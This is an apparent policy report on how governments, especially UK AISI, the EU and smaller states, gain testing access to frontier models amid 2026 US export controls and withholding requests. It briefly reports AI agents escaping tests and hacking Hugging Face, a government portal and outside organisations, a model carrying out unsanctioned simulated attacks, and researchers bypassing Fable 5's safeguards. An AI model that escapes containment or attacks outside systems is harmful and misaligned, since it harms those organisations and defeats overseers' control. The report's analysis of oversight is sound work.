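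In June 2026, Singapore's institute, its media regulator IMDA and Microsoft agreed to work on a framework for giving governments and infrastructure operators access to frontier models for testing. TechNode Global reports that they will write a white paper on what governments need and what developers can offer. The work could be useful to every smaller state, but for now it is only a study of access. Singapore EDB also describes a joint project with Google in which Singapore tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In May 2026, the digital ministry signed an MoU with OpenAI on an initiative called "OpenAI for Singapore" (MDDI, *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI*, 2026). DigitalToday's list of OpenAI's agreements with safety institutes doesn't include this MoU.

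Canada has obtained an unusual kind of access from OpenAI. In April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and criticism of how OpenAI had handled the attacker's account, AI minister Evan Solomon announced that Canada's institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols". The term suggests internal rules rather than models. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* reports that the institute was preparing a report on them.

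In June, Canada joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses. Global News (2026) reports that Anthropic was adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries at the time. A government in the programme can use Mythos to protect its networks, but the programme's stated purpose is not to evaluate the model. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions an MoU on safety research and testing, but it is with Cohere, a Canadian company.

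India does not appear to have a testing agreement with a foreign developer. At its AI summit in February 2026, Indian and foreign companies made voluntary commitments, the first on sharing anonymised data about how people use AI. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that companies can still choose their evaluation methods. Axios (2026) reports that Google DeepMind announced work with Indian agencies on science and education, and describes the summit as part of a shift from safety towards business.

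Rwanda, a low-income country, has an agreement with Anthropic that is entirely about using AI. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, lists support for eliminating cervical cancer, reducing malaria and training public servants. Anthropic says the agreement also includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators. This support may be more useful to Rwanda than a testing programme it would struggle to staff. But a state that builds Claude into its schools and health service has an obvious interest in hearing when the model fails, and neither account mentions incident notices.

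### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it is faster than legislation and requires no new government powers, and that developers show more to testers they have accepted and are more candid with a body that can't punish them. UK AISI is a good test of this argument because it has had some of the best access in the world without the power to compel it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of the frontier laboratories.

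In Britain, voluntary testing began sooner than Parliament could have passed a law. Google DeepMind has worked with the British institute on testing since November 2023, the month the institute was founded. Other governments have signed agreements quickly but before they were ready to test. Australia signed with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, and almost eight weeks later the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described its institute as "currently being established".

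Voluntary access can also be deep, as the tests of models with their safeguards off in Britain and the United States show. But the developer chooses its examiner. It may choose an institute because it is skilled, which is good for everyone, because it expects the institute to be friendly, or because the institute's government is a valuable customer. Most of the agreements in the table provide for discussion of testing methods rather than access to a model. UK AISI's deep access is therefore evidence of what a favoured institute can get, but a poor guide to what the next institute will be offered.

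Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-release tests, which rely on trust, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A company would probably be slower to expose its weaknesses to a body that could fine it. But the institute also needs the company's goodwill to test the next model, so it has a reason to soften its findings.

Developers' funding and hiring add to this concern. OpenAI has pledged about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by UK AISI, and Microsoft has also contributed, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. The money supports research projects in eight countries rather than tests of OpenAI's models, but it still makes OpenAI a donor to an institute that tests its models. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US institute when it signed its agreement with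 Anthropic in 2024, now works for Anthropic and speaks for it on the Rwandan partnership.

Commercial promises may have a similar effect. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it. The Google and Australian MoUs rule out any advantage in procurement, but they can't remove a minister's reluctance to embarrass a company that is helping with schools and hospitals. In Britain, the department that signs these agreements is also UK AISI's parent department.

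There is no public evidence that a developer has suppressed one of UK AISI's findings. Less than four weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, which an institute beholden to developers would probably not have done. However, outsiders wouldn't hear of a finding that the institute had dropped, so its critical reports can't show that no findings have been suppressed.

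Not needing legislation is the most fragile of the four advantages. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, more than four times as long as it later had to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It had done nothing to lose the developers' trust, but it had no legal claim to the models. A binding contract might have given the developers a reason to refuse the White House's request, but it would not have protected them if they had defied a lawful order.

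## The home government's power to permit or block access

A developer can give a foreign institute access only if its home government does not object. In June 2026, the United States cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models by legal order. In September, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, and no legal basis for that request is public.

### Licences, deemed exports and requests

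The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Usually BIS publishes a list of goods, software and technology, and exporters can look up whether they need a licence. BIS can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone. BIS does not consult the public first, and outsiders may learn of the letter only if someone announces or leaks it.

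A licence requirement is less restrictive than a ban, because the US Commerce Department can approve an application. But the exporter normally applies, so a foreign institute depends on the developer to argue for its access.

Under US export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, and releasing it abroad to a citizen of a third country is a deemed reexport. If BIS controlled access to a model, its developer could need a licence to let a British tester use it in San Francisco or a Canadian member of UK AISI use it in London. The developer could also need licences for its own foreign engineers.

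Officials can also ask a developer to wait without ordering it to. A request carries no stated penalty, and a foreign institute can't read its terms or appeal it. Companies still have good reasons to agree, since they want government contracts and know an order may follow. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government can order companies to provide what they currently offer voluntarily.

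An executive order of 2 June 2026 made such requests more formal. It invites developers to show certain new models to US agencies before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so a foreign institute can't be sure whether US agencies expect to see a particular model first. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the testing period as 30 days before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying.

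The US government used all these tools within about four months.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Stated legal force | Effect on foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access for US agencies | Voluntary | None directly |
| By 12 June | Asked Anthropic to pause its latest release | None | None, as Anthropic did not agree |
| 12 June | Is-informed letter on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Binding, with penalties | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
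| 26 June | Second letter, exempting approved partners for Mythos 5 | Binding | Only those working for Anthropic or an approved partner could regain Mythos 5 |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None | Most had to wait |
| 30 June | Third letter, ending the licence requirement | Binding | Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 mostly did not |
| September | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI | None | UK AISI lost early access |
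| October | Dropped that request | None | UK AISI could regain early access |

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and resorted to export controls when this failed. Another official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

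According to Mayer Brown, a letter that Anthropic received from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June required it to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or transfer within a country of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Many press accounts describe the letter as a ban on foreign access, but Anthropic could have applied for a licence to supply UK AISI. It is not publicly known whether it did.

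The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave the second ground a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person regardless of country.

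The claim to control remote use also went against opinions BIS published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software used over the internet. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. But Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the courts may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them. The legal doubts give a foreign institute little assurance of access, because a developer facing penalties will usually comply with an order before contesting it. Anthropic publicly disputed the directive but switched the models off the same night.

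The order to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 cut off Americans too. It took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This may have helped foreign users in the end, because American businesses had also lost the models and wanted them back. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If developers build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans.

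Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. Foreign users still lost access to the model three days after its launch.

### Britain's exemption and ENISA's lost place

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had his government lobby the White House the following weekend to restore British access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes a source who gave the request "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide, and the eventual relaxation did.

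An exemption for the whole of Britain would have been hard to apply, because Anthropic would have had to identify British users among hundreds of millions. A licence for UK AISI alone would have avoided this problem, because the institute, which had already tested Fable 5, is a single organisation with a known staff. The difficulty of checking nationality therefore can't explain the refusal, unless Britain asked only for the broader exemption.

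At the end of May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic told the European Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After the directive, ENISA learned that it could no longer join. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that already had access, but according to Bloomberg's reports, Anthropic had promised ENISA a place and not yet provided it.

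Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview, the version from April, to about 200 organisations in the programme, and some of them kept access throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the directive did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview.

Excluding ENISA may have been partly Anthropic's choice. If the letter covered only the two new models, Anthropic could lawfully have given ENISA the preview. But Mayer Brown describes a control on "Mythos and Fable models", which a cautious lawyer could read as including every version. Techzine infers that Anthropic decided case by case with the export rules in mind, but the company has not explained its criteria. Adding a foreign government agency days after receiving such a letter would have been bold, even if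 the letter allowed it.

Brussels then opened talks with the White House. The EU had spent weeks persuading Anthropic, and the company's agreement was no longer enough.

### The partial and full lifting of the controls

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The letter also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A source cited in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) said more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access.

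A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while a tester at the British government's own institute could not. The American government now gave less weight to the nationality of individual users, but it still decided which organisations could have the model. Fable 5 remained blocked for everyone, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI announced a similar restriction the same day, although it is not known to have received an export order. At the administration's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government, while Wingrove and Metz write that the government approved them. Approval would give the government much more power, because officials could remove a foreign institute from the list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to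 have approval in mind when he objected to "the government picking the customers".

On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as ending the licence requirement for all exports of the models, including deemed exports and deemed reexports. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also compared Fable 5 with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the exploit. If this is right, the technique had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government never published a rival analysis.

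Alongside the news, Anthropic promised to expand early access to its models and their safeguards for "designated government partners" in the United States, and to have its staff help them during testing. No foreign institute appears in these commitments. It is unclear whether Commerce demanded these commitments as a condition, but they gave American agencies a stronger claim to see the next model first.

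Ending the legal controls on Mythos 5 did little to widen foreign access. Anthropic at first limited the model to US organisations and wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for foreign partners. ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) dates the announcement to 10 September, 72 days after Commerce dropped the licence requirement.

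The American restrictions explain only part of this delay, since Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the type and scope of access. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models by then, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. The US government had therefore not blocked EU access to American models in general.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

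By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September for approved partners only. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to ENISA or UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that comparable US bodies had received it, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests.

Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Bloomberg. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

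In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. A senior official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

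The request may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says that Anthropic appeared to have followed it. If the official's account of the policy is accurate, the policy would have applied on 1 September too. The limit to US organisations also resembles the one the government approved for Mythos 5 in June.

But no one has published a request or an order about Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, and that release began only two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. So if there was an American policy, it did not stop every developer from working with the institute before launch. US agencies may already have finished with Astra, or OpenAI may not have received a request by then.

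Anthropic could also have acted alone. It may have wanted to avoid a repeat of June, when it lost two models to an export order. Wariness of UK AISI after the institute's accident with Mythos 5 in July is a less likely motive. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every other foreign organisation as well.

The government had some influence either way, but the public record doesn't show whether it asked for this particular model. The September request is better documented, though the reports of it also rely on unnamed sources and an unnamed official. There is even less evidence about how OpenAI responded.

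The official's claim about "every new frontier model" also calls for caution, because UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and Astra before its September launch. A policy of letting US agencies go first would fit these tests only if the institute still had time to test after them.

If the agencies test strictly in turn, that time can easily disappear. Suppose US agencies use the full 30 days mentioned in the executive order, and UK AISI then needs 20 business days, which the EU's code treats as appropriate. The developer would have to hold back a finished model for about 58 days, and few would wait that long in a competitive market. If the developer launched as soon as the US agencies had finished, UK AISI would get no pre-release access, even though no one had formally refused it. Testing at the same time would avoid this and let the developer launch after 30 days.

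### The American reasons and the allies' reply

US officials say a model that finds unknown software flaws could help attackers, so American agencies want to use it to repair their own systems before others get it. In June, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus had been hardened, which might take a few weeks. The official who defended the September request gave a similar reason.

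This is a reasonable argument for delaying a wide release. It is a weaker argument against giving UK AISI access, because only a small team of testers working for an allied government would use the model. The institute could still leak information, or lose control of an agent as it did in July, but the home government could make secure testing a condition of access.

The allies also have systems to repair, and a head start for American agencies leaves everyone else exposed when the model launches. Britain has shown that early use of frontier models can help. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that two British government pilots had used such models to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in its systems.

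The other American concern is keeping models away from hostile users, and Commerce cited military-intelligence users in its June letter. A worldwide control is harder to evade than one limited to China and Russia, because people can hide their location and nationality online. That could justify cutting off ordinary customers until Anthropic had fixed the safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Commerce would refuse to license an allied institute whose staff it could identify.

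Allies reply that testing by partners also finds flaws, so excluding them makes everyone, including Americans, less safe. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis. RUSI argues only that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators need deeper access to help developers find jailbreaks.

The events of 2026 mostly support this reply. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had not blocked before launch. UK AISI had taken part in the pre-launch testing, so its involvement does not guarantee that every weakness will be caught, but different testers clearly do find different things. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also found worse behaviour than OpenAI's own tests had suggested.

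The allies' reply doesn't show that they need to test before US agencies, or even at the same time. Flaws that UK AISI finds a month later are still useful to know about, though less so once the model is on sale. The American reasons therefore support early access for US agencies and perhaps a short delay for foreign customers, but not a rule that leaves a trusted institute no time to test before release.

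The rule looks even stranger given the models launched on 22 September. Once customers could use Opus 5.5, the rule kept little from UK AISI except what ordinary customers don't get, such as the versions without safeguards that a government tester most needs. The official also said that these are American companies, but that is a claim to priority with no security reason given for it.

### What Britain regained in October

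On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House, according to a Reuters summary in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release.

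According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan was asked whether the arrangement would last and said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

His caution was justified. Britain had got the US to drop an objection, but neither government published a text that would stop the US from raising it again. No public document sets out how long the arrangement lasts, which models it covers or whether US agencies still test first. Even after the reversal, a developer can decline to provide a model for its own reasons, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5.1.

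UK AISI had also lacked Anthropic's strongest model for longer than the 17 days usually associated with the request. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke, and he did not say whether the institute would now receive it.

The best evidence that access has since been restored is that OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's release and with its safeguards off.

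No comparable test of an unreleased Anthropic model had become public by early December. The institute may have run one without announcing it, but Narayan's confidence is the only public sign that Anthropic has resumed early access. Google and Microsoft have their own agreements with Britain, but no published pre-release test since October confirms that either still gives early access. The September request reportedly named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to Google's and Microsoft's models may never have stopped.

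UK AISI plans to test other companies' models on its Zero Energy cyber range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The results will show which other developers have restored access if the tests take place before the models launch, but would reveal much less if the models have already been released.

No one has announced any new access for other states, and the October reports concern only UK AISI. When the Commission last described ENISA's access, in September, the agency had Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances.

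## Laws that compel developers to give access

A smaller state can require any company that sells a model in its market to open the model to inspection, even though it cannot make rules for the laboratory in California where the developer trains it. A developer that refuses risks a fine or the loss of its customers in that state. The EU has gone furthest with this kind of law. The weakness of such laws is that they normally cover only models a developer wants to sell in the market concerned.

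### What the European Commission can demand

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets duties for every company, including foreign ones, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The developer may do this testing itself. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

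| Article | What the Commission can do | When | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check compliance, or when its expert panel needs the information | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with technical access | When the information is insufficient, or the panel warns of a systemic risk | None |
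| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | After finding a breach or a serious systemic risk | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach, including a refusal to cooperate | None |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must already keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a request.

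Under Article 92, the provision that matters most to a testing body, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers the means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Neither source mentions access to models with their safeguards off. A developer might argue that it only has to provide the version on sale, and the Commission would presumably reply that it can't judge a model's risks if the model keeps refusing the test requests.

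A developer threatened with corrective measures can offer commitments instead, which the European Commission can make legally binding. Nothing in the published British or Australian memoranda of understanding is legally binding. Fines are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for developers with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

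The Commission can use these enforcement powers to find out whether a developer has obeyed the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, but not to get access to a model just because the Commission's experts want to study it. The powers also don't give the EU a general right to test a model before release, when testing is most useful.

The EU's code of practice covers external testing in more detail, but it applies only to companies that have signed it. Most leading Western developers have signed, though Meta has not. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU has since removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity.

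### The EU's attempt to obtain Mythos Preview

The EU wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before any of these powers took effect. Anthropic announced the model 117 days before then, on 7 April 2026, and supplied it only to selected organisations. For about seven weeks Anthropic offered the EU no access, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber. BlockPort's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while the exchanges with Anthropic were good but had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access.

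Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the end of May, shortly before the American directive. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had meanwhile told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

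The new powers probably would not have helped in April. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale anywhere. If it had supplied the model to a European company through Glasswing, the Commission could have argued that the model was on the EU market even without a public launch. If every recipient was outside the EU, the Commission had no model on the EU market to evaluate, although Europeans would still have been exposed to anyone who stole or misused it. A law that covers only models placed on the market is therefore weakest for those a developer considers too dangerous to sell.

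ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September, 39 days after the powers took effect. The law may have encouraged Anthropic to give this access, but none of the accounts mentions Article 92. The access also went to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

### Models that escape from testing

Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers testing. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers say this puts testing outside the Commission's authority (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

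A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the rules more broadly. The official said the Commission will not apply them during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another theory from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

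The official's reading stretches a law about products, since a developer that loses control of a model hasn't sold it to anyone. The Commission would have a stronger case if an agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU. The developer would then already have Article 55 duties for that model, and would find it harder to describe further testing as pre-release research. This argument wouldn't cover an unreleased model. The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, so it may be collecting the facts it needs for the broader reading.

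### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) says the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and that the requests were a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

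Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 a provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Christoph writes that a company that fails to respond can be fined.

Virkkunen said some developers received no letter because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). If developers can avoid a formal request by talking to the Commission early, the law may produce some voluntary cooperation that never appears in the enforcement record.

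OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents on the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 14 October, Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but a Commission spokesperson later confirmed to Bloomberg that both had replied and that the Commission was assessing their answers.

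In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had obtained answers but was not known to have compelled a test of any model. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests this pace is normal. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of August 2023, when that law's main duties took effect for large platforms, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. An institute that wants to test a model before launch can't wait that long. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, in four days.

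Staffing also constrains the AI Office. In spring 2026 it had more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. By the end of July it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, Fortune (2026) reports. A Pour Demain study cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission also plans to draw on a panel of 60 scientists and specialised safety firms, which would help with testing but can't make enforcement decisions for it.

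### What other states have put into law

Schwab and colleagues provide the best comparison with the rest of the world. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on general-purpose AI covering risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and monitoring, and incident reporting. They accepted no news reports or summaries as evidence, applied the same eight-step test to every text, and recorded a provision as absent only after a complete search found none. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

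Only 22% of the identified provisions are in binding law. Among provisions on evaluation, the share is about 4% (six of 136). Four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of those four apply to the model's developer: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act.

The study's abstract nonetheless says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The inconsistency may arise because the Korean law places its duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that deploy their models. The distinction matters little to an institute seeking access, because a developer can evaluate its own model without giving anyone else access. Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. Eleven jurisdictions have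 an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

These numbers describe legal texts, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take non-binding ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study also leaves out national security law, which may give some governments powers of inspection, and companies' voluntary commitments, which UK AISI relies on for access. The sample isn't random, and the researchers based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which they acknowledge makes the EU look better.

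Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make evaluations mandatory, but none has passed. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts said they did not expect it to advance in its present form, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills come closer to giving outsiders access, because they would have a regulator accredit external auditors.

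UK AISI has no statutory mandate, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposal for mandatory incident reports would not by itself let the institute test models. A British access law could most easily reach Google DeepMind's London laboratory. To reach OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have to make access a condition of selling in the British market, much as the EU's law applies to companies that sell in the EU.

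Some states put conditions on local buyers instead. Japan requires generative AI that its government buys to be tested before release and again after a major model update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A foreign developer that wants these customers has to cooperate to some extent. But the buyer probably sees only the commercial product, which is much less than UK AISI gets.

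### The argument for legislating

The case for a statutory right of access has four premises:

1. Models built abroad can seriously harm people in the state.
2. The state needs access to manage that danger, and developers or their home governments may refuse it.
3. Developers want to sell in the state enough to accept the duty.
4. The state can make good use of the access and is willing to punish a refusal.

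If all four hold, the state has good reason to make access a condition of sale.

The possibility of harm is hard to dispute after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. The need for a legal right to access is also well supported, since Anthropic kept the EU waiting in April and did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Open-weight models and other institutes' published results can partly replace direct access, but they don't show how a new closed model behaves.

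Whether developers would accept the duty depends on how much they would lose by leaving the market, and the EU's experience is a poor guide to what they would do in a much smaller one. A state also needs trained testers, because without them it could collect documents under such a law but would struggle to check them. A state that lacks testers might do better to build a team first and legislate once the team has specific requests, though it would then have to negotiate early access without legal backing.

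### Leicht's case against it

The argument also assumes that a law would do more good than harm. Anton Leicht denies this in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* for laws that try to influence how foreign companies develop AI. He wrote in January 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules on AI models.

He expects such laws to fail because a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can enlist the US government against it. He argues that regulation through a domestic market works best while few politicians are paying attention, because officials can settle the details quietly and companies build their compliance systems before serious opposition forms. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may have succeeded this way. AI is now far too prominent for that, and the US government closely watches who tries to regulate American companies.

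Leicht also thinks the attempt does damage, because it lets American opponents of AI safety rules dismiss them as European imports and uses up a state's scarce influence in Washington on a rule that mostly benefits the rest of the world. He would rather these states prepare for misuse of AI and for its economic effects. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) proposes aiming to lead in adapting frontier AI to government and the economy.

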